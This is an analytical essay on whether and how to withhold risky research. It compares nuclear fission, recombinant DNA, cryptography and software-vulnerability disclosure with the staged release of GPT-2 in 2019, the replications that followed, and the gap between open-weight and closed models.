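Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, noted that biology had established institutions and procedures for handling risky research, such as specialist bodies that classify microorganisms by danger. They thought similar institutions in AI could make decisions more legitimate and stop laboratories from using misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. In the H5N1 case, biology's expert board was only advisory, and the experiments were finished before it saw them. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggested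 assessing some AI projects before they begin, which would help prevent such late reviews. They acknowledged that this would be difficult because much AI research produces general abilities that people can use for many purposes.

### How far the comparisons apply to AI

The cases differ in ways that affect whether AI researchers could expect secrecy to work.

| Case | Who could do the work | Materials needed | Who could decide | How long the restriction lasted |
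|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939–40 | A few well-equipped laboratories in several countries | Uranium and a suitable moderator | Each laboratory; from mid-1940, Breit's committee in the United States | Weeks in 1939; the 1940 system became part of wartime secrecy |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Many biologists, once Boyer's method spread | Ordinary laboratory supplies | Berg's committee, then the NIH through its grants | About seven months for the pause; results stayed public |
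| 1918 genome, 2005 | Specialists who could build a virus | A laboratory, but no rare materials | The US government, which chose to publish | None |
| H5N1, 2011–12 | A small number of specialist laboratories | The virus, animals and a secure laboratory | Authors and journals, on the board's advice | About five to six months for the papers; a year for the experiments |

For most of the early debate, AI was closest to recombinant DNA in the number of people who could work on it. Anyone with a computer could try, and no single funder paid for most of the research. AI researchers posted their own papers online, so persuading a few journal editors would have achieved much less than it did for Breit. The field also had no equivalent of the NIH, and no official board that a laboratory could ask for advice about a risky result.

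As models grew, training them came to require a great deal of computing power, which a government can track more easily than an idea, much as it can track uranium. A trained model is more like the 1918 flu genome, because anyone who obtains it can skip most of the difficult work. This favours withholding model weights over withholding papers, at least while training remains expensive.

AI research may also move faster than biology once the necessary knowledge is public. In the Google DeepMind paper *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that AI will make new hypotheses almost free to produce, while physical experiments will remain slow and expensive. They expect faster progress in fields where computers can check the results. Much AI research can be checked this way, so a developer with a dangerous idea would not face the delays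 that a biologist would.

Alexander argued on Slate Star Codex that a temporary monopoly on AI might be tolerable, since the United States was once the only country with nuclear weapons and mostly did not press its advantage. Hibbard's objection works well against this argument. He held that weapons are a poor analogy for AI because an elite can use AI selfishly without destroying what it rules. If he is right, the owner of an advanced AI would have fewer reasons to hold back than the United States had.

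The best answer to Hibbard is that the other comparisons do not depend on anyone wanting to use a weapon. Recombinant DNA was a useful technology, and the people at Asilomar feared accidents. Joliot wanted to use fission to generate electricity. In both cases, well-meaning researchers had to decide what to do with valuable results that might also cause a disaster, and AI researchers face the same decision. The analogy is therefore a reasonable guide to how scientists handle dangerous knowledge, but it is little help in predicting how the owner of a powerful AI would behave.

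The nuclear case also suggests that secrecy can be hard to end. Wellerstein told Grace that the physicists' self-censorship gradually turned into government and then military secrecy between 1939 and 1943. The people who set up this secrecy thought it would be temporary, and even military planners expected most of it to end soon after the war. Vannevar Bush, who had organised American wartime science, warned President Truman in September 1945 that the country could not keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists. AI presents a similar problem, since withholding a method from careless developers also keeps it from most of the researchers who might work out how to make it safe.

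## What computer security and cryptography showed about disclosure

Most AI researchers had trained in computing, so when they began to worry about publication they looked to computer security before physics or biology. In 2009 a LessWrong reader dismissed the wish to keep Eurisko's code private as "security by obscurity". In 2019 OpenAI called its staged release of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Responsible disclosure is security researchers' term for warning a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. OpenAI's critics used arguments from the same field to demand full publication. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, traced these borrowings and doubted that the lessons of computer security applied to AI.

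### The National Security Agency and the cryptographers

Until the 1970s the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had a near-monopoly on advanced cryptography. In 1976 Martin Hellman of Stanford and his student Whitfield Diffie published the principles of public-key cryptography. Anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. Two strangers can therefore write to each other securely without first meeting to agree on a secret key.

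In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineering society that had published Hellman's work and was about to host a symposium on it, warning that such activities might break arms export law. He gave only his home address, but he turned out to work for the NSA. According to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), the agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, denied trying to suppress the research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

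Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) interviewed Hellman and Inman about the dispute. Stanford's lawyer thought Hellman's group could legally publish and promised that the university would defend them, but warned that it could not go to jail for them. He advised Hellman to present his two students' papers himself, since a long court case would be harder on the students. That October the students stood on stage while Hellman spoke, and the government took no action.

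The NSA had serious reasons to worry about publication. Foreign governments might adopt codes that the agency could not break, or learn that their existing codes were weak. Publication might also expose American codes, which had to last for decades. In 1982 some American equipment dated from soon after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing equipment to last until 2030.

Hellman agreed that secrecy had helped the Allies during the war. But businesses now depended on computers, and he argued that weak commercial cryptography itself threatened national security. He had tried not to interfere with the NSA's work, but its staff would not tell him which subjects to avoid. Telling him would have revealed which subjects were sensitive, a risk Bostrom later called an attention hazard.

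The government also used patent law to restrict disclosure. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, not to disclose how his encryption device worked, and told him he could get two years in prison if he did. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order about a cheap voice scrambler. After public protests, the office lifted both orders within the year.

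### Voluntary review and why it failed

Inman wanted a law to restrict cryptographic research but could not get one through Congress. In 1980 a group of academics and the NSA's general counsel began work on a compromise. Authors would send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal, and the NSA would explain any changes it wanted as far as it could. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Even then, the author could still publish. Davida, the only member of the group to dissent, feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

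By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, and it settled both cases with the authors. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) reports that the agency requested few changes and that academic research suffered no apparent lasting harm. Davida disagreed, telling Markoff (1989) in *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* that the NSA had "bullied the academic community".

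Markoff was reporting on a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the students from the 1977 symposium, who now worked at Xerox. Xerox said the NSA had asked it not to publish the paper, though the agency said it had no record of a review. A colleague who had read the draft gave it to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 sites around the world. Merkle objected, but the paper was already out. The decision had fallen to the person keenest to publish, as in the unilateralist's curse.

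Inman recalled that the review system "fell apart" after about a decade because people had found so many uses for cryptography. But the National Research Council wrote in 1996 that the system was still in effect, so it may have remained formally in place while fewer people used it.

Open publication prevailed partly because the law and the press favored the researchers and many people wanted the results. Three researchers at MIT received 7,000 requests when they offered copies of a report on RSA, a public-key system that later secured most encrypted Internet traffic. The NSA had approved the grant that helped pay for RSA because the proposal was too vague for its reviewers to see what might come of it. Secrecy did not prevent independent discovery. The Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* notes that the British agency GCHQ had secretly developed public-key methods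 in 1973, unknown to Diffie and Hellman.

The NSA still had influence over research funding and technical standards. It wanted IBM to shorten the key in a national encryption standard from 64 bits to 48, and the two compromised on 56. An attacker then had 1/256 as many keys to try as with a 64-bit key.

Inman later said that foreign governments and others had been slow to adopt the new methods, so the damage was smaller than he had feared. He had also come to share Hellman's worry about poorly protected companies, and cited the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter jet. Given the choice again, he would have asked how quickly the researchers could make their systems available. His change of mind is strong evidence for publication because he had tried to prevent it. But a cipher mainly protects the person who uses it, which is not true of all AI software.

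Hellman also regretted that, at the height of the dispute, he had listened to his ego instead of working out what was right, though he would still have done most of the same things. An AI researcher deciding whether to publish an exciting result is no more impartial than he was.

Even supporters of voluntary review had reason to doubt that it would suit AI. Wallerstein pointed out that cryptography had only a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year, and that the agency reviewing the papers used cryptography in its own work. AI in 2019 was a far larger field and had no such agency.

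### Three ways to handle a software flaw

Computer security researchers have argued over three policies for handling newly found software flaws. Under secrecy, whoever finds a flaw tells nobody outside the company that makes the software. This works only while attackers don't find the flaw, and it gives the company little reason to fix it quickly. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once. Users can then switch off the faulty program, and the company is under pressure to repair it, but attackers can exploit the flaw before a repair exists. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise: the finder tells the company privately, then publishes after the company has had time to write a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw.

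A private warning may achieve nothing if it comes without a publication date. In *Dan Farmer* (Grimes, 2005), the security expert Dan Farmer described finding a fairly serious problem in the White House's computers. He wrote to the White House several times before publishing a survey that mentioned the problem, and got no reply.

### The release of SATAN

Farmer had tested public disclosure on a larger scale in 1995, when he and the Dutch-based programmer Wietse Venema released SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks. It scanned computers over the Internet for about ten common weaknesses and explained how to fix them. In a description that Dietz (1995) passed on to other administrators in *Summary*, Venema said that security experts had already published all of these weaknesses and that SATAN did not break into the computers it scanned.

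Farmer expected attackers to use SATAN and thought this would force administrators to repair their systems. The Los Angeles Times article *Computer World Expects Devil of a Time With Satan Program* (1995) reported that dozens of known holes often stayed open even though fixes existed. Mike Higgins, who led the Defense Department's computer security team, compared the release to handing a gun to a 12-year-old. He and others asked Farmer to give the program only to a small group of responsible people, but Farmer refused.

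Farmer and Venema planned to release the program in stages, to selected experts on 24 February, to major sites on 15 March and to everyone on 5 April. The schedule gave administrators some time to prepare, but it did not keep the program from attackers. Farmer had watched an intruder, apparently the hacker Kevin Mitnick, steal an early copy at the beginning of February.

CERT (1995), a security response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, took a middle view. It warned that SATAN made old weaknesses easy to find, which increased the danger to anyone who had not fixed them. It listed the fixes and noted that administrators who ran SATAN would see what an attacker would see.

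SATAN seems to have caused less trouble than people feared. *Quotes about SATAN* includes newspaper warnings that compared the program to rifles and rocket launchers, as well as a later comment that it "announces itself like a rock concert" in the logs of the computer it scans. Farmer said in 2005 that the uproar had made people want security products. But he was defending his own decision, and neither he nor CERT compared the number of break-ins before and after the release.

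### From discovery to repair

Suppose a researcher finds that a web server sends its password file to anyone who makes an unusually long request. Under coordinated disclosure, four things happen:

1. She tells the company privately and says when she will publish.
2. Its programmers reproduce the fault and add a few lines of code that reject long requests.
3. The company tests the patch and sends it to users, many of whose computers install it automatically.
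4. She publishes the details. Administrators check that they have the patch, and other programmers look for the same mistake in their own code.

When a researcher publishes a software flaw after a patch is available, attackers read her report too, but the method it describes works only on computers without the patch. If a million computers run the program and 95% have installed the patch, 50,000 remain vulnerable, and their owners have a good reason to install it. If she had published before the patch was available, attackers could have targeted all one million.

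SATAN itself went through a short version of this process. Its first public version had a flaw that could disclose a password. CERT's *SATAN Vulnerability* (1995), dated 16 days after the release, corrected an earlier warning about the flaw and described a repaired version.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe of the Future of Humanity Institute asked whether publishing research makes deliberate misuse more or less harmful. They left out accidents and the ordinary benefits of science, so publishing research could be worthwhile even if it made misuse more harmful.

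To assess how much publication helps attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe first considered whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from other attackers. Researchers often justify publishing by saying that another group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe rejected this excuse because every group could use it, and said researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

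They then considered whether attackers could use published research. Attackers have to notice and understand it, and may need money, equipment or further knowledge to apply it. Attackers can also learn from defensive work, since the design of a detector may show how to evade it.

Publication helps attackers most when they are in what Shevlane and Dafoe called the "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use an idea but not to discover it. In an invented example, a novice might have a 5% chance of carrying out an attack if the method is published and no chance if it isn't. For a criminal programmer the chances might be 80% and 10%, and for a foreign intelligence agency 100% and 90%. Publication then adds 5 percentage points for the novice, 70 for the criminal and 10 for the agency.

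Who benefits from a release also depends on its form. A new idea is most useful to capable groups that had nearly found it themselves, while code helps less skilled people. Model weights help anyone who cannot afford to train the model.

Shevlane and Dafoe applied the same two considerations to defenders and added three more: how many extra people would work on a defence, whether a good defence exists, and how hard it is to spread. The table compares a software flaw with a text generator that imitates people.

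| Factor | Software flaw | Text generator |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Often, because flaws are common and fairly easy to find | Some governments might, but most fraudsters would not |
| Can attackers use it? | Easily, if someone publishes a ready-made attack | Easily with the weights, less easily with only a paper |
| Would defenders get it anyway? | Perhaps not, since a program may have many hidden flaws | Often, because large Internet companies employ AI researchers |
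| Will more people work on a defence? | Yes, especially at the company that made the program | Yes, for instance on ways to detect generated text |
| Is there a good defence? | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Detection, which works imperfectly |
| How hard is the defence to spread? | Easy, through automatic updates | Hard, if people have to change how they judge what they read |

The last two rows explain most of their doubt about AI. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive by phone. They exploited the habit of recognising people by their voices, which is too useful to give up. Telling the public to distrust what it hears or reads would be a poor substitute for a patch, because people might stop believing true information too.

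Automatic detection can help, but attackers can adapt to it. A University of Washington team built Grover, a program that writes fake news, partly to help detect such articles. When the team filtered out the articles its detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector trained on many of them. A detector for telephone fraud might have to monitor private calls, and would sometimes flag honest callers.

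This difficulty also arises outside AI. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he had followed the customs of computer security, where repairs are easy.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would. They based this on a comparison of how defences work in the two fields and did not count attacks. They also advised researchers to judge a whole line of work and what it might lead to, because the faults that make one model useless to criminals may disappear in the next.

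### The argument that defenders need the same tools

Rowan Zellers, who worked on Grover, argued that attackers could easily build such a model and that defenders needed one to study. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, gave a similar justification for publishing a language model. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, estimated that a foreign government could build its own version of GPT-2 for about $100,000, a sum that the small organisations it might target could not afford. The only practical defence he could see was for many people to use the same tools to identify and answer disinformation.

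But Howard also saw value in delaying release by a couple of months. He compared immediate release to a "zero-day" attack, which exploits a flaw before anyone has had time to prepare, and he ended undecided.

Shevlane and Dafoe answered the general argument by saying that researchers should consider all attackers, not only governments. Many criminals have neither the skill nor the computing power to build a model. They also thought that the defenders would often be companies such as Facebook, which could develop the knowledge themselves. This answer works for a large company, but not for a local newspaper or an election office. Those organisations could still use a model hosted by its developer, so their need for tools does not by itself justify releasing the weights to everyone.

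The two sides also disagreed about how long to wait. Aaron Gokaslan, a student who had helped replicate GPT-2, objected that security researchers often delay publication by only about a month. A month is reasonable if programmers can write a patch in that time, but there is no reason to expect people to learn to recognise imitation voices or text that quickly. Whittlestone and Ovadya noted that a delay could help if people used it to build defences, though some researchers doubted that restricting a model would work at all.

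### AI that finds software flaws

Shevlane and Dafoe's contrast is weaker when AI is used to attack software, because developers can respond with a patch. A model that can find software flaws is more like SATAN than a text generator, since a company can use it to check its own programs before an attacker does. But SATAN looked for weaknesses that already had fixes, while a capable AI may find new ones. Releasing it to everyone at once could expose many programs before their makers had patches ready.

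An AI that also repairs flaws would reduce this danger and strengthen the case that defenders need the best tools. The calculation in *The Oracle's Gambit* supports giving defenders such a model first when it is much better than the one attackers already have, but a calculation is weaker evidence than a record of attacks prevented.

Faster repair does not solve the problem Farmer complained about in 1995, that administrators ignored patches they already had. Even if an AI writes a patch in minutes, somebody has to check that it does not break the program and install it on every computer that needs it.

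## Does withholding a model work? GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but released only the smallest of four versions. It released the others over the next nine months. This was the first prominent attempt by an AI laboratory to hold back a trained model because people might misuse it. The 2018 report on malicious use had raised that option. By the time OpenAI released the largest version, three other groups had published models of about the same size.

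| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | What else OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Published a paper and the code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Offered the two larger versions to selected partners |
| 20 August | 774 million | Published a model contract for sharing unreleased models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Reported what it had learned about the risks |

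Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights. OpenAI first announced slightly lower parameter counts for the three smaller versions (117, 345 and 762 million), and some accounts still use them.

### What GPT-2 could do

GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text from all the words before it. To write, it picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. OpenAI trained the model on 8 million web pages (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). To avoid low-quality pages, it used only those that people had linked to on the discussion site Reddit and that other users had rated favourably. GPT-2 had more than ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, GPT, and was trained on more than ten times as much text, but the method was much the same.

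Learning to predict words also made GPT-2 moderately good at tasks it had not been trained for. It scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score above 92%. GPT-2 could also translate and summarise a little, though not as well as specialised programs.

GPT-2's writing attracted the most attention. OpenAI gave it two sentences about scientists who had found a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued with several paragraphs that read like a plausible news story, in which a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz finds the animals, but it mistakenly gave the unicorns four horns. About half its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, and it did worse on technical ones. It also sometimes made basic physical errors, such as describing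 fires burning under water.

OpenAI feared that people would use a program like GPT-2 to write misleading news, spam and abusive posts, and to impersonate others. A program can write thousands of fake product reviews, far more than a person could by hand. OpenAI had already shown that GPT-2, after some further training on Amazon reviews, could write new ones with a chosen star rating and type of product.

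OpenAI withheld the larger models' weights, the training data and the training code. It knew that some researchers could rebuild GPT-2 and publish the result, but it hoped to limit how many could do so at first and to give people time to discuss what such programs would mean. It wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. It released the small model under a licence that asked people to use it responsibly but did not define "responsibly".

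### How OpenAI reached the decision

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, describes how OpenAI's staff experimented with GPT-2 as it improved during 2018. A senior member of staff, whom the thesis identifies by a pseudonym, recalled that nobody was sure whether to worry about "deep fakes for text", and that some colleagues asked him not to release the model before the American elections that November. That winter he generated false stories about Theresa May and Brexit and posted them for his colleagues. He took care not to show only the best ones, and he thought they alarmed people.

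Besides preventing misuse, OpenAI wanted to do something "symbolic" by withholding the model, the same man said. He expected AI to advance so quickly that publishing everything would look very odd within a few years, and he thought researchers should practise other habits before they urgently needed them. Competition affected the timing. In January 2019 Google researchers published a post about a related program and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting uses. OpenAI's staff expected Google to release its work in the usual way and wanted to frame the discussion first.

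People describing their own decision a year or more later may make it sound more orderly than it was. But the admission about symbolism makes this account more believable, because critics had accused OpenAI of making a show of its caution.

### Readers, detectors and the search for misuse

From May, OpenAI called the plan "staged release". It would publish one version, watch how people used it while studying the larger ones, and then decide about the next. The decision on the 355-million-parameter version depended partly on how easily various users could produce coherent text with it and how soon others were likely to publish something similar.

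One question was whether GPT-2's writing would fool readers. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University showed people articles by GPT-2 and real articles from the *New York Times*. OpenAI reported in August that in one group of readers, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible and 83% found the real ones credible. A person had selected the GPT-2 articles from a larger number, as a propagandist would, so the results reflected human selection as well as the program's writing. The study also measured whether readers found an article credible, not whether it changed their views about an election.

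Another question was whether software could detect the fakes. OpenAI put the accuracy of existing detectors in the low to mid 90s, and lower if someone had trained the generator further on a particular kind of text. It thought a working system would need accuracy of 99.9% or more.

The difference between 95% and 99.9% accuracy is large when most text is genuine. Suppose a website receives a million articles, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and its detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It catches 9,500 fakes but also flags 49,500 articles by people, so about five out of six flagged articles are genuine. At 99.9%, it catches 9,990 fakes and wrongly flags 990 articles. OpenAI concluded that detectors would need help from human judgement and from information about where a text came from.

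Four outside groups studied the larger models under agreements with OpenAI. The Cornell researchers continued their work on disinformation, a team at the University of Oregon looked for bias in GPT-2's output, and one at the University of Texas tested how well detectors worked on text from retrained versions. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use the model. That kind of study can establish what extremists could do with a text generator, but finding out whether any of them use one requires a search for real cases.

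OpenAI looked for real cases of misuse. According to Shevlane, its November report was cautiously optimistic because machine-written disinformation had not yet appeared on public platforms as people had feared. This is useful evidence against the most alarming predictions, but weaker evidence that nobody misused GPT-2, since investigators would have trouble finding text good enough to fool readers and detectors. In April, an OpenAI employee had told a colleague that they were nowhere near having enough research to make good decisions about the larger versions.

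### The Grover team's objection

Rowan Zellers and his colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI thought OpenAI had its priorities backwards. They wanted to study how a propagandist would use a program like GPT-2. OpenAI offered them access, but Zellers told Shevlane that the offer covered only one of the mid-sized versions, through a demonstration page and without the weights.

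Zellers's team also could not change how the program chose its words. GPT-2 gives every possible next word a probability, and OpenAI's version picked only from the most likely ones. Text produced this way never contains a surprising word, so a detector can spot it fairly easily. An attacker would use a subtler method, and the team wanted to test that.

So they built their own model, Grover, in about two months and published a paper on it in late May. They trained it on news articles with their headlines and web addresses, which let a user enter a headline and a newspaper's address and get a matching article. Readers rated Grover's propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people.

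The team then turned Grover into a detector and found that it was good at recognising its own articles. They argued that the best defence against a text generator was the generator itself, because a program that has learned to write such text needs only some further training to recognise it. If they were right, withholding the strongest model also withholds the strongest detector. Zellers told Shevlane that he thought not releasing GPT-2 was the biggest danger.

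His own team compromised by publishing the training code, detectors of every size and the smaller generators, but withholding the largest generator because some colleagues thought it dangerous. Researchers could get it by e-mailing him, and he looked them up on Google to check who they were. This check would not have stopped a patient impostor. Shevlane also raised the possibility that an attacker could work backwards from the public detector to the generator, since the detector was an adapted copy of it.

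Shevlane doubted the larger argument too. A good detector protects nobody until websites run it on everything their users write, pay for it, and persuade the users to accept it. Generators may also become so good that no program can tell their output from human writing. Shevlane asked Zellers why releasing machine guns along with bulletproof vests would not make the world safer. Zellers agreed that it would not, but said researchers should be able to study the guns.

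That reply supports giving the model to researchers, which does not require giving it to everyone. It is a good argument against OpenAI's partnership scheme, with its four groups and restrictions, but a poor one against withholding the weights from the public.

### The student who changed his mind

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had rebuilt the largest GPT-2 and would publish it unless somebody persuaded him not to. He had assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. He also told Shevlane that copying GPT-2 seemed much cooler because OpenAI had made it mysterious and frightening. He had never worked with this type of network before and spent about 200 hours on the project. He said OpenAI's published code was "basically 80% of what you need".

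The computing would have cost him about $43,000, but Google provided it free, under a programme for researchers and start-ups.

Leahy e-mailed OpenAI, and the next day Jack Clark and some of GPT-2's developers spoke to him. Clark described possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had publicly, including disinformation like Russia's on social media during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy took this seriously but still planned to publish.

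A researcher at MIRI then made a different argument. He said that releasing GPT-2 would probably do little direct harm, but that it would set a bad precedent. A laboratory might one day build something dangerous and need time to make it safe, and it would be more likely to take that time if other researchers were used to respecting such delays. Leahy agreed at once. He did not want to become known as the first person to break the norm, and he did not release his model.

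Leahy's copy of GPT-2 later turned out to be much weaker than the original, so publishing it would have done little to help attackers. Even so, the episode suggests that talking to someone who can release a model alone sometimes persuades them not to. It worked here because Leahy announced his plan before acting and already admired MIRI, and a laboratory cannot count on either.

### The copies that came out

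By 20 August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-sized copy. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, graduate students at Brown University, released a 1.5-billion-parameter model for anyone to download. On standard tests it was generally slightly worse than OpenAI's largest version and better than the second largest. Gokaslan and Cohen had asked some of GPT-2's developers for technical advice and received no answer, and they did not consult OpenAI's policy staff before publishing.

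Their project used about $500,000 of computing, which Google again provided free. Most of it was wasted, because they trained ten models and the first was the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that a patient person could do it for less than $10,000 by letting a single training run take more than a month. He concluded that GPT-2 was so cheap to copy that a staged release did not make sense.

In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, which had 1.6 billion parameters and was easier to steer. Users could, for example, ask it to write in the style of Reddit's conspiracy theory forum. Salesforce had discussed the ethics with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and other groups, but not with OpenAI's policy staff. Zellers's team released its largest generator the same month, citing the other public models.

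| Model | Builder | What happened to the full-sized version |
|---|---|---|
| Grover | University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI | Built by May, public in September |
| Leahy's copy | An undergraduate in Germany | Built by June, withheld |
| OpenGPT-2 | Gokaslan and Cohen | Public on 22 August |
| Megatron (8.3 billion parameters) | The chip maker NVIDIA | Code public in August, weights withheld |
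| CTRL (1.6 billion parameters) | Salesforce | Public in September |

Shevlane estimated that staged release delayed malicious actors' access to a model like the largest GPT-2 by about four to seven months, and called the strategy a partial success.

Companies that sold computing power had a commercial reason to shorten the delay. Google wanted researchers to write programs for its own chips, which for a while were the easiest way to train a model of this size. NVIDIA responded by releasing free code for training even larger models on its chips. But both companies wanted to avoid bad publicity. According to Gokaslan, Google's team asked him and Cohen to release their model quietly, after the attention Leahy had received. A laboratory that withholds a model therefore has to consider the firms that would profit from a copy as well as its direct rivals.

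### Why other laboratories went along

Several companies held back models of their own. Hugging Face, a company committed to open-source AI, said it would publish nothing larger than OpenAI had. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, thought people were exaggerating the danger of fake news but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for its colleagues. In early 2020 Google trained a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters and Microsoft trained a language model with 17 billion. Neither company released the weights.

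Shevlane thought companies found it easier than universities did to withhold a model. A company can stop an employee from publishing, but a professor at another university has no obligation to OpenAI. Companies also employ lawyers, policy specialists and press officers, who tend to anticipate problems. Researchers everywhere build their careers on papers, which gives them an incentive to build their own version of a fashionable model that its developer keeps private.

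The companies' behaviour shows that restraint can spread without a law or formal agreement, but it doesn't show that they thought the models were dangerous. Someone at Hugging Face told Shevlane that it would have been unfair to publish a large model based so heavily on OpenAI's work, and a senior member of OpenAI believed that NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad press. Shevlane could not interview the people who built the models that Google, Microsoft and Facebook withheld.

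### What the critics objected to

Many researchers thought the secrecy was out of proportion to the danger. GPT-2 was a larger version of programs already well known in the field, and one critic wrote that the work was entirely mainstream research. Another joked that GPT-2 had apparently become dangerous by improving the record perplexity on a collection of Wikipedia articles from 18.3 to 17.5. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.

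This was one of GPT-2's smallest gains. OpenAI reported a much larger one on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where perplexity fell from 99 to 8.6. But the critics had found a real difficulty, which Shevlane calls the identification problem. Withholding a model is useful only if the laboratory can identify an ability that is both dangerous and new, which is hard because AI usually advances by small steps that many groups take at about the same time. Focusing on new abilities also narrows the discussion. OpenAI concentrated on fake text because GPT-2 was clearly ahead there, although language models could also help a government read its citizens' messages, which earlier programs did about as well.

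Critics also suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. University researchers already felt that company laboratories got too much credit, and calling a model too dangerous to release implies that it is a breakthrough. OpenAI added to the suspicion by letting journalists try GPT-2 before other scientists could. One researcher complained that the laboratory had made a big deal of the decision to the press before discussing it with academics.

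A senior member of OpenAI did not deny that it had wanted attention. He told Shevlane that by heavily publicizing the dangers, OpenAI had made it harder for other companies to present a new AI as purely good news. Those companies' later caution gives this claim some support, but the claim does not explain why reporters needed to see the model first. The complaint about that seems fair to me as a matter of scientific courtesy, though it has little bearing on whether OpenAI should have made the weights public.

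The restrictions prevented academics from testing OpenAI's claims or looking for weaknesses in the larger models. A postdoctoral researcher told Shevlane that people learn what a model can do, good or bad, only when many of them try it. A doctoral student made the same argument but acknowledged that once everyone has found out that a model is dangerous, it is too late to withhold it. OpenAI's policy staff replied that AI researchers could help with detection, but that none of them knew how somebody might use such a program to bring down a government in East Africa, so OpenAI was consulting disinformation experts about that. Howard, who argued for release the day after the announcement, also wanted people from many fields to take part.

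Other researchers told Shevlane that misuse was a matter for governments, or that somebody else would build the same thing anyway. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* disagreed, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make, that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth, and that AI research would be unsustainable unless researchers considered how others would use their models.

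### What the delay achieved

Little misuse of GPT-2 came to light in 2019, but nobody can know whether there would have been more if OpenAI had released everything in February. The delay may have prevented some harm, or GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to interest criminals, who could already hire people to write.

Gokaslan and Cohen's copy of GPT-2 was public for almost eleven weeks before OpenAI released its own model, and OpenAI still reported no wave of machine-written disinformation. This suggests that GPT-2's limitations mattered more than OpenAI's decision to withhold it. But eleven weeks is a short time, and a careful propagandist might not have noticed or trusted a student project.

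Whether a delay helps also depends on how people use the time. Researchers spent the months building detectors and studying how readers react, but the detectors were not accurate enough for a website to rely on. By the full release in November, nobody had a defence that made it much safer than it would have been in February.

The delay might have lasted longer if OpenAI had given researchers more access. Both Zellers's team and the Brown students built their own models after failing to get the access they wanted. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 report, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" should choose who gets early access. It argued that outside auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

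Early access carries a risk of leaks. In 2022, Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before releasing the weights. The weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Staged release sometimes showed OpenAI things it had not foreseen. In 2021 the company released CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, in the same gradual way. OpenAI's staff had worried about surveillance, but users soon combined CLIP with other programs to generate pictures from descriptions, which had not been one of the company's main concerns.

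### How soon others catch up in 2026

Leading models now cost far too much for a student with borrowed computing power to copy, but large companies publish the weights of models that are not far behind. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months and 7 points. By contrast, an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of scores on a test called WeirdML.

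The true lag may be longer than four months. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and found that the gap was almost twice as large on the private tests. The lag also varies by subject. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

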